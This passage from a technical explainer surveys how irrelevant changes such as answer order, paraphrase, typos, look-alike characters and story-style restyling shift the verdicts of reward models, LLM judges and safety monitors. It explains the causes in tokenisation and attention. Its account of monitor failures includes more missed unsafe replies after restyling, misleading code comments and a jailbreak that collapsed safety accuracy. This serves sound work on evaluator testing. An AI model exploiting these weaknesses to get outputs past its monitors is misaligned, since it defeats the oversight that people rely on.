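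Worst-order accuracy, the strictest measure, counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested, so it depends on how many orders are tried. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) uses it for multiple-choice questions under the name "adversarial order". For questions with five options, the paper tests the first 24 of the 120 possible orders, so accuracy over all 120 can only be the same or lower. If the orders are listed in dictionary order, the first 24 all keep the same option in first place, so a partial set of orders should be chosen at random. Random variation in the model's sampled answers also lowers worst-order accuracy. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each run, whatever the order, has only a 29% chance of being right on all 24 independent runs. A fair baseline is therefore how often the model is right on all 24 repeats of a single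 order.

For evaluators that return scores, testers can average the difference between the two scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports both the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference between orders. Squaring gives large shifts more weight. Differences of 2, 2, 2 and 2 points have a mean of 2 and a mean square of 4, while differences of 0, 0, 0 and 6 have a mean of 1.5 and a mean square of 9. When the judges in that paper gave scores without first writing out their reasoning, the mean squared difference always improved, even where the mean absolute difference got worse.

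### False negatives in safety monitors

A safety monitor's false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs that it labels safe. The change in this rate after an irrelevant alteration is often more informative than the drop in accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same when the monitor misses more unsafe inputs but raises fewer false alarms.

Eiras and colleagues tested WildGuard, an openly available monitor, on 50 safe and 50 unsafe replies. In the original style, it missed 1 unsafe reply and wrongly flagged 6 safe ones. When the same replies were restyled to read like stories, it missed 6 and wrongly flagged 3. Total errors rose only from 7 to 9, so accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, but the false negative rate rose from 2% to 12%.

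Five more misses out of 50 is weak evidence. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. But two of the other three monitors had larger increases in misses on the same stories, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The false negative rate is also incomplete. A monitor that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero in every style. If a rewrite causes five new misses and corrects five old ones, the rate stays the same even though ten verdicts change. The developer therefore also needs the false positive rate (the share of safe inputs that the monitor labels unsafe) and the flip rate on unsafe inputs.

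### Sampling error

A flip rate from a limited number of cases is an estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, an approximate 95% interval extends

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

on either side. A flip rate of 10% on 400 cases has an interval of about 3 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 7% and 13%. The 26% in the worked example comes from only 100 pairs and could be anything from about 17% to 35%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

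When there are no flips, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. With no flips in 400 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which may be too high for a monitor that checks millions of actions. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 40 prompts make 400 tests, but if one prompt is ambiguous, all ten of its paraphrases may flip together. The developer should then calculate the uncertainty from the 40 prompts.

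### Accuracy, consistency and response to real changes

Consistency alone proves nothing: a monitor that labels every input "safe" never flips, and if only 1% of inputs are unsafe it is also 99% accurate. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and p_e is the share that would match if the evaluator gave each verdict at its current rate but independently of the input. For the monitor that always answers "safe", both are 0.99, so kappa is zero.

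Repeatability is weak evidence of robustness. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run. They found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which was the most repeatable of the judges they tested for repeatability and also had the largest position bias.

Among existing judges, consistency and accuracy tend to go together. The consistency test by Feng and colleagues uses no labels, yet it ranked models much as two benchmarks with known correct answers did, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. A consistency test is therefore a reasonable first screen when labels are scarce. The correlation is weak evidence of accuracy in a model trained to be consistent, because a model can be consistent by giving the same verdict to everything.

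Similar models can also have nearly the same accuracy but different flip rates. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, built two reward models that compare videos. Both were about 69% accurate on the researchers' own benchmark, but one flipped its preference on 21% of pairs and the other on 16%.

An acceptance test for an evaluator therefore needs three reports together:

1. Accuracy on unaltered cases, with false negatives and false positives shown separately for a safety monitor.
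2. Consistency under each irrelevant change in the specification, next to the flip rate for identical inputs.
3. Response to changes that should alter the verdict.

This follows the design of CheckList, a method for testing NLP models introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList combines simple cases with known answers, invariance tests (where changing the input should leave the output the same), and directional tests (where the output should change in a specified way). The last two also work on unlabelled inputs, because they compare the model's outputs before and after the change.

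In the third report, counting changed verdicts is not enough, because an evaluator that decides by coin toss changes its verdict half the time. A stricter rule counts a pair of inputs as passed only if the evaluator judges both correctly. For the imagined monitor of a coding agent, one such pair would be the two `rm` commands that differ by a single space, when the user asked only to delete the "build" folder. A monitor that always answers "safe" passes no such pairs, and one that decides by coin toss passes a quarter of them.

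All three reports must describe the same evaluator at the same threshold. A monitor that blocks any action scoring above 0.01 will miss very little, and one that blocks only actions scoring above 0.99 may hardly ever flip its decisions. Reporting the first monitor's miss rate with the second's flip rate would wrongly suggest that a single monitor achieves both. The developer should also set the pass marks before seeing the results.

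### Changes held out of training

If a developer trains an evaluator to ignore paraphrases and then tests it on paraphrases, a low flip rate may only mean that the evaluator has learned to ignore the kinds of rewording that one paraphrasing program produces. Users will reword text in other ways, make typos and change the layout. The developer must therefore reserve some types of change for the test.

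Wu and colleagues trained reward models on paraphrases from one language model, then tested them on paraphrases from the same model and on many changes not included in training, such as typos and added quotation marks. They compared using the paraphrases as extra training examples with using them in a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

| Accuracy drop on safety questions | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty for different scores |
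|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| All other changes | 9.1 points | 7.4 points | 5.8 points |

The extra examples removed about four fifths of the drop on paraphrases, the change used in training, but less than a fifth on the other changes, where the penalty did better. A developer who had tested only paraphrases would have picked the extra examples, even though their benefit carried over less well to other changes.

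A change no longer counts as held out once results on it influence a decision. If the developer tries ten training settings and keeps the one with the fewest flips on typos, the result on typos is too optimistic, and the final figure has to come from a change that played no part in the choice. The order of two answers is a special case because only one swap is possible, so there is no similar change to hold out. New answer pairs are enough for a fair test in that case, though a developer who wants the judge to rank longer lists should also test list lengths that were left out of training.

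## How much verdicts change in practice

Irrelevant input changes alter the verdicts of reward models, judges and safety monitors. The effect ranges from almost nothing to a reversed ranking, depending on the change, the evaluator and, for judges, how close the two answers are in quality.

### Wording and layout in reward models

reWordBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, contains the widest published range of changes for reward models. It applies 28 of them to the questions in RewardBench. Some insert text into a fixed template, some imitate natural noise such as typos, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions. The researchers tested seven reward models that score one response at a time and three generative ones that compare two. They chose the models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, so all ten are now old.

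In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer", so a model could score 100% by looking for the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from just over 95% to 73%, the largest fall among the ten models tested. A model that relied only on the box would have fallen to zero, so this one was partly judging the mathematics. The accuracy of InternLM2-20B-Reward rose by one point.

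A fall in accuracy limits what the flip rate can be. If accuracy falls from 95% to 73%, at least 22% of the verdicts must have changed. Only 5% were wrong before, so at most 5% can have gone from wrong to right, and in that case 27% must have gone from right to wrong. The flip rate is therefore between 22% and 32%.

The table gives accuracy before and after seven of the changes for three of the models. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The starting accuracy varies because not every change applies to every question.

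| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama, 8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | Skywork-Critic, 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Minified code | 93% → 91% | 80% → 62% | 99% → 96% |
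| Swapped answer formats | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

How easily people notice a change is a poor guide to its effect on the models. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e", lower all three models' scores by at least 20 points. Typos in nearly a third of the words are easy to notice, but they lower the 70B model's score by only 2 points. The difference probably comes from tokenisation, because a word with a foreign character breaks into unusual tokens, though typos also do this to some extent.

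When the misleading comments described the correct program as bad and the wrong one as good, eight of the ten models scored below 50%, worse than guessing. When Wu and colleagues put the same negative comment on both programs, most of the models lost little or no accuracy, because their reactions to the comment largely cancelled out in the ranking. Tests that apply each change equally to both responses can therefore hide large shifts in the scores. Wu and colleagues confirm this for other changes, some of which barely affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a long way.

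Some irrelevant changes made a model more accurate. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 71% of pairs correctly in their original form and 83% after the researchers added strings of empty statements such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both responses. This gain indicates instability as much as a loss would, because the added words carry no information about which response is better. An average over models or changes would count it as an improvement.

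A few of the 28 changes test more than invariance. One encodes the question with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and explains the cipher in the prompt. A model that cannot decode the text has to judge the answers without the question, so some loss of accuracy is excusable. But GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92% to 28%, and failing to decode the question should not by itself push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

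The changes also altered the models' ranking. The most accurate of the seven single-response models lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A shift of only one or two points was enough to change the leader, because three of the seven scored 92% on the full set of original questions and a fourth scored 91%. A small lead on RewardBench is therefore a poor reason to prefer one reward model to another.

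### Length, hedging and the user's opinion

More recent reward models have similar weaknesses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

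To test the effect of length, the researchers paired a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, then had a language model rewrite the correct solution to be nearly three times as long. A reward model should prefer the correct solution at either length.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
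| Skywork-V2-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and its 83.7% on verbose solutions reflects their length more than their correctness. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had selected training data to keep the models from favouring long answers. Errors introduced by the rewriting might account for some of the loss, but they would not explain why it differs so much between models given the same solutions.

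One test of hedging compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". A reward model may fairly score a hedged answer somewhat lower, but it should still prefer a hedged correct answer to a wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer models.

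A user's opinion can also change the verdict, even though it doesn't affect which answer is correct. The researchers kept only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the prompt contained no suggestion, then added a wrong answer as the user's own suggestion. The models switched to the user's answer in between 24% (Skywork-V2-Qwen, 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases, with the Allen Institute's model at 58%. These figures count only changes from a right verdict to a wrong one.

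Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more typical each response was of one language model than of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This is the weakest of their findings, because a language model's style may be related to the quality of its answers, and a correlation can't separate the effects of style and quality.

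### Position effects in reward models

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect a reward model's scores, just as the order of the responses cannot affect a model that scores them one at a time. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of option order by moving the correct option through positions A to D and measuring how often each reward model gave the correct answer the highest score.

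The reported standard deviations in accuracy across the four positions range from 2% to 28%, although a few of the detailed figures are below 1%. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between the accuracy at one position and the average over all four. The 28% figure is for DeBERTa on mathematics questions. Among newer models, the figures range from 0.8 points for Skywork-V2-Llama on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to 17.2 points for the 0.6B Skywork model on the mathematics questions.

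When the researchers listed the options in an ordinary sentence, without letters, Skywork-V2-Llama's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 1.8 points, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed a large position effect in one of the best reward models available. DeBERTa favoured the last option, whereas the newer models tended to favour the first over the last.

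### The order of two answers

Judges that compare two answers can be far less stable. Feng and colleagues showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted a pair as inconsistent unless the second verdict mirrored the first. Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

Random sampling contributes to these rates, but it cannot explain the first one. Suppose that order has no effect on a judge, so that in either order it prefers A with probability a, prefers B with probability b and declares a tie with probability t. Two independent runs then agree with probability

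a² + b² + t²

The three probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is smallest when they are equal, at one third. A judge unaffected by order can therefore be inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs, however random its verdicts. Llama3-8B-Instruct exceeded that limit by almost ten points, so order must have influenced it. The other two rates are below the limit, so randomness alone could explain them, though that is unlikely for a capable model on pairs with a clear winner.

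Feng and colleagues then tested 13 judges on 650 questions, each with six candidate answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. The hard set resembles the judge's task in reinforcement learning or in picking the best of many responses, where one model writes all the candidates.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
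|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

Every judge was much less consistent on the hard pairs. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in the detailed results is 43.6%. Flips between two nearly equal answers do less harm than flips between a good answer and a bad one, because little quality is lost when the judge picks the worse answer. But flips between nearly equal answers can still distort training if they always favour the same position.

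How often a judge is inconsistent also depends on the type of question. On hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on about 29% of mathematics and safety questions, but on 57% of those that test precise instruction-following. A judge's overall inconsistency rate therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test.

Feng and colleagues also gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate-level annotators, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. To keep annotators from remembering their earlier verdicts, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals. Gemini-2.5-Pro's figures compare the model only with itself, so these results do not show that it is more consistent than a person.

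Changing the form of the task also changed verdicts. Feng and colleagues had judges score each answer separately and checked whether the scores implied the same preferences as direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat's preferences matched in 78% of cases on the easy set and 42% on the hard set. Claude-3-Haiku's matched in only 46% of cases on the easy set. Some of the mismatch may come from ties, which are likely when a judge scores similar answers on a coarse scale. Even so, if a team switches from comparing answers to scoring them, its earlier tests may no longer apply.

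### Separating preference from position

An inconsistency rate does not reveal how strongly a judge favours a position, or which one. *BayesJudge* estimates this directly. It describes each pair by a number θ, which is positive if the judge prefers answer A on its merits, and each judge by a number β, which is positive if the judge favours whatever comes first. The logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A over B is then

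2θ + 2β when A comes first

2θ − 2β when A comes second

Adding the two expressions cancels β and subtracting them cancels θ, so

θ = (sum of the two log-odds) / 4

β = (difference between the two log-odds) / 4

The judge in the earlier example gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, with no ties. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so θ is 0.76 and β is 0.34. If the two answers were equally good, θ would be zero and the judge would pick the first with a probability of about 0.66. This bias would not show up in a count of flips, because the judge favours A in both orders.

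If each pair is shown in only one order, the log-odds give the sum of θ and β, and more data cannot separate them. Many judges return a label without a probability, so in practice *BayesJudge* has to combine evidence from many swapped pairs. In its main experiment, on summaries of news articles, it detected a systematic order effect in GPT-4o-mini.

The method assumes that a judge's position bias is the same on every pair. If a judge favours the first answer in mathematics and the second in creative writing, the two biases can cancel out and leave β close to zero. A near-zero estimate, like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, therefore doesn't rule out verdicts that depend on the order of the answers.

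### The order of a scoring rubric

Judges that grade a single answer avoid the problem of answer order, but their prompts typically include a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, and those descriptions can be listed in different orders. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available judges on four datasets of conversations, stories and summaries.

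Researchers presented each five-point rubric in ten orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that gave an answer the same score in every order would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias on the same prompts, picking the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B's picks were almost even.

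To compare rubrics of different lengths, Xu and colleagues use Cramér's V, which is 0 if a judge picks all positions equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one:

V = √( χ² / (N(n − 1)) )

Here n is the number of positions, N is the number of judgements, and χ² is a standard statistic that grows as the counts become less equal. For Gemma-3-27B on the 16,000 judgements of summaries, χ² is 1,691.7, which gives a V of 0.16. Rubrics with three or five levels mostly had less bias than those with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, average V was 0.11 with five levels and 0.22 with nine, so a finer scale can make scores less reliable.

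Many rubrics also require the judge to score several criteria at once, such as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The order of these criteria affected the scores in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion that Xu and colleagues tested. On average, a criterion's mean score differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its best and worst positions, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B.

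These shifts can change which answer ranks first. On three of the datasets, each prompt had four candidate answers. Xu and colleagues ranked them once by their average score over ten rubric orders and once by their average over ten runs with the standard order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias overall, the top answer differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

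Ties may account for part of this. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, where ten runs with the same order return nearly the same whole number every time. Several candidates can then tie for the top score, and averaging over different orders will often separate them. Choosing a different winner from a tie is much less serious than overturning a clear preference, but the published percentages combine the two.

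Simple changes to the prompt did not remove the bias. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the options, the average position effect fell by only 1%. Writing the rubric as prose made the effect 21% larger. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the effect by about a third.

### Output style in safety monitors

There is less evidence on safety monitors, but their errors matter more because a missed unsafe reply reaches the user. Eiras and colleagues found that changing the style of a reply, but not its content, raised a monitor's false negative rate by up to 0.24, or 24 more misses per 100 unsafe replies. The increase for WildGuard was less than half as large when they restyled replies as stories. A monitor that scores well on one style may therefore fail when the model it supervises starts to write in another.

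*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more data. It compared 6,642 human-verified labels with the verdicts of language models that judge whether replies are harmful. The judges' performance often fell close to chance when the replies came from different models or different kinds of attack. These replies differ in content as well as style, so the audit shows that monitors generalise poorly, but not how much of the failure is due to irrelevant changes.

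Judges that compare replies to safety-related prompts are also affected by the order of the replies. On the safety questions among Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, inconsistency ranged from 22.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deliberate attacks can do far more damage than accidental changes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one published jailbreak prompt cut a 70B generative reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 91% to 8%, but barely affected another model of the same size.

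### Which figures can be compared

Rates from different studies rarely measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues report net falls in accuracy, Feng and colleagues count inconsistent pairs, and Xu and colleagues compare the winner when orders are averaged with the winner under one fixed order. So a 22-point fall for a reward model, a 25% inconsistency rate for a judge and a change of winner on 25% of prompts are not equally serious. Rates can be soundly compared only between models tested on the same questions in the same study.

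The table compares models from the same family, which can show whether larger models' verdicts change less. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Family | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | Accuracy drop, swapped answer formats | 8B: 15 points | 70B: 15 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen | Spread over option positions, mathematics | 0.6B: 17.2 points | 8B: 7.8 points | Fein and colleagues |
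| Qwen2.5 | Order inconsistency, hard pairs | 3B: 68.7% | 7B: 81.5% | Feng and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Order inconsistency, hard pairs | 4B: 38.8% | 235B: 33.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS | Rubric position bias (V), five levels | 20B: 0.080 | 120B: 0.019 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | Rubric position bias (V), five levels | 9B: 0.040 | 27B: 0.042 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma-3 | Rubric position bias (V), five levels | 12B: 0.069 | 27B: 0.114 | Xu and colleagues |

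The larger model is clearly steadier in two of the seven rows and slightly steadier in a third. Two rows show little or no difference, and in the other two the larger model is worse. Qwen3 also has a 30B model, which was inconsistent on 41.3% of hard pairs, more than the 4B model. This may be because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation goes into a verdict, and a worse guide to how stable the verdict will be.

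Having the model reason more before its verdict has also had mixed results. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort from low to high. In the rubric tests by Xu and colleagues, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved sharply from low to medium effort on one dataset, then got slightly worse at high effort.

Newer models tend to do better than the oldest ones, but the trend is uneven. DeBERTa had the largest position effects in nearly all of the tests by Fein and colleagues, but the smallest penalty for hedging. Most of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested date from 2024 or 2025, and Xu and colleagues say that they could not afford to test the latest commercial models. The rates in these studies are therefore poor estimates for the strongest judges of late 2026. Position bias does not necessarily disappear with newer models. *BayesJudge*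 found a strong bias towards second answers in Claude-Haiku-4.5, so a developer who replaces one judge with another has to measure position bias again.

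## Why irrelevant changes alter the verdict

An irrelevant change can alter a verdict because the evaluator learned the wrong rule, because the order of the text enters its calculations, or because the edit produces different tokens. Each cause matters more when the two answers were nearly tied. The causes call for different remedies. For example, better training data can correct a wrong rule but can't remove position from a transformer's calculations. The best evidence for a cause is an intervention that changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. A correlation is weaker evidence because a third factor may explain it.

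### Preference data fit more than one rule

Annotators might compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the better one, which is also the longer one in 90 pairs. A rule that rewards quality would fit all 100 choices, and a rule that rewards length would fit 90. A large network can memorise the ten exceptions, so it could fit the training set perfectly and still rank new answers by length.

The training loss shows how attractive the length rule is. A model that gives every answer the same score has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 per pair. If it gives the longer answer a lead of d points, the average loss is

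L = −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

which is smallest at d = 2.20, where it equals 0.33. Length alone removes more than half of the loss.

A perfect measure of quality would do better, but the network has only an estimate. Suppose this estimate picks out the better answer in 85% of pairs, whether or not that answer is longer. The loss is then lowest when the network gives a lead of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 points to the answer that seems better and 2.20 points to the longer one. Whenever the two cues disagree, the longer answer scores higher. If someone pads the worse answer until it is longer, the better answer goes from 3.9 points ahead to about half a point behind. On new pairs where length is unrelated to quality, the network is right half the time, although its estimate of quality alone would be right on 85%. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help, because the proportions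 would stay the same.

Wu and colleagues point out that real preference datasets are also usually small, because each label in principle requires human judgement. The evaluator then has to handle a much wider range of text than the dataset contains.

Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested share one training pipeline but start from different language models. When the options for mathematics questions were listed in a sentence, Skywork-V2-Llama had a gap of 24.3 points between the first and last option positions, while the other two had gaps of only 4.4 and 7.5 points. The shared pipeline therefore did not fully determine how the models respond to option order. The starting models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate which difference caused the larger gap.

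A benchmark can't expose a wrong rule if that rule also picks the correct answers, as a preference for boxed answers does in RewardBench's mathematics questions. One item asks for an angle of a triangle inscribed in a circle. The correct solution gives 76° in a box, while the wrong one gives 90° under a heading, so a high score could reflect skill at geometry, a preference for boxes, or both.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of content and format in the model whose accuracy fell from just over 95% to 73% when Wu and colleagues swapped the formats. Suppose the correct solution leads by m + b before the swap and m − b after it, where m comes from the content and b is a fixed bonus for the box. If m is normally distributed, the two accuracies imply that b is about half a standard deviation of m, and that the model would be right on about 87% of pairs if both solutions had the same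 format. On these assumptions, the benchmark overstated the model's mathematical judgement by about eight percentage points.

### Order enters the calculation

Swapping the two answers in a judge's prompt changes their distances from the final token, which yields the verdict, and these distances enter the rotary encoding. If each answer has 50 tokens and the final token comes right after them, the first answer ends 51 positions before that token and the second ends one position before it. Swapping the answers exchanges these distances. It also reverses which answer's tokens can attend to the other's, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

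*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that token order affects a transformer only through the attention mask and the position encoding. The other operations process each token separately, so they give the same result wherever the token stands. Changing only the mask or only the encoding leaves the other source of order in place, so the paper's remedy, PINE, changes both.

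The mask gives more weight to early text, and the effect grows with depth. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves this for networks made only of attention layers. For example, suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of the three original vectors. In the next layer, it becomes the average of three vectors that all contain the first token, but only one of them contains the third. The first token's share therefore keeps growing, and in the theorem it approaches 100% as layers are added.

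Position encoding pulls towards nearby text. For a simple encoding that subtracts m from the attention score per token of distance, Wu, Wang and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back, after t layers, is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) counts the routes by which the token's content can arrive through intermediate tokens. Influence peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak lies about 300 tokens back in a network of 32 layers and 600 back in one of 64. Rotary encoding has a similar but much gentler pull, at least if the model relies mainly on the parts of each vector that rotate slowly.

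The same researchers trained small attention networks from scratch to vary the attention mask, position encoding and training data independently. Each network had to find the item in a list of eight that matched a query and return its label. Even when the match was equally likely to appear anywhere in the training lists, the networks were biased toward early positions, and extra layers increased the bias. Both kinds of position encoding reduced it. When the match always came first or last in training, networks with a position encoding did worst on items in the middle of the list, a weakness also seen in large language models. These experiments show that architecture and data can each cause position bias, though in networks far simpler than a judge.

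With attention alone, a very deep model would draw almost entirely on the first token, but real models don't. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Each token therefore keeps some of its own content, which favours recent text. The table continues the three-token example.

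| Make-up of the last token's vector | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 45% | 25% | 30% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the strength of these connections in real models, predicted how much influence each position would have, and compared the predictions with measurements, including tests that blanked out input tokens. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on attention alone. The measured influence is well founded because blanking out a token is an intervention, but the division into three forces is a theory that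 fits those measurements.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for opposing effects of the mask and the encoding in a trained model. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which answered a question, and moved that document through the list. Then they blocked attention between documents but kept the rotary encoding. Blocking generally reduced performance more when the key document came early, which suggests that the mask biases the model toward distant text. With attention blocked, the model generally did better when the key document came late, which suggests that the encoding biases it toward nearby text. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Blocking attention also stops the model from relating one document to another, so the loss is not purely an effect of position.

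The task was question answering, and their results on judging are mixed. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Attention between answers | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Normal | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Blocked | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Normal | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Blocked | 61.3% | 52.2% |

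With attention blocked, the Llama judge leaned towards the second answer, as the hypothesis predicts, but the Qwen judge leaned towards the first.

Larger judges in these tests tended to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second. Qwen1.5-Chat with 4B parameters was right on 29.5% of pairs when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. For the 110B version, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. This fits the theory that greater depth biases models towards early text, since larger models usually have more layers. But the correlation doesn't show that depth is the cause, because models of different sizes also differ in other ways.

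### Small edits produce different tokens

A language model receives a sequence of token numbers, not letters. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look the same but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might have a single entry for "ocean" in Latin letters. If the "e" is replaced with a Cyrillic "е", that entry no longer matches, so the tokeniser uses smaller pieces, perhaps "oc", the Cyrillic letter and "an". The model then starts from three vectors instead of one, and nothing in its architecture makes them equivalent to "ocean". It would have to learn the equivalence from examples, but few documents mix alphabets within a word.

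Extra spaces are a milder change. Many tokenisers treat a full stop with a space before it as a different token from one without. Both tokens are common in ordinary text, which may explain why spaces around punctuation lower the accuracy of the three reward models tabulated earlier by at most three points. An edit that adds tokens also shifts everything after it, which changes the distances used in the rotary encoding.

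The tests by Wu and colleagues show that such edits cause verdicts to change. They don't isolate the effect of tokenisation, because a word containing a foreign letter is also rare in training data. A cleaner test would keep every character the same but force the tokeniser to split the words differently.

### Close answers flip easily

A shift in the scores reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the gap between the answers. Let A lead B by m points, and let an irrelevant change move that lead by a random amount that averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The chance of a reversal is

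P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If s is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 points reverses 27% of the time, a lead of one point 2% of the time, and a lead of two points about once in 30,000 cases. The same instability in the scores can therefore look serious on one test set and negligible on another. This is probably part of the reason why the judges that Feng and colleagues tested were less consistent on hard pairs, although the easy and hard pairs also differed in which models wrote the answers.

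Choosing the best of many responses creates close cases, where a small shift in one score will often change which response is chosen. If the scores of 64 responses follow a bell curve, the top two are on average about 0.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two responses picked at random.

### Causal graphs of the reward

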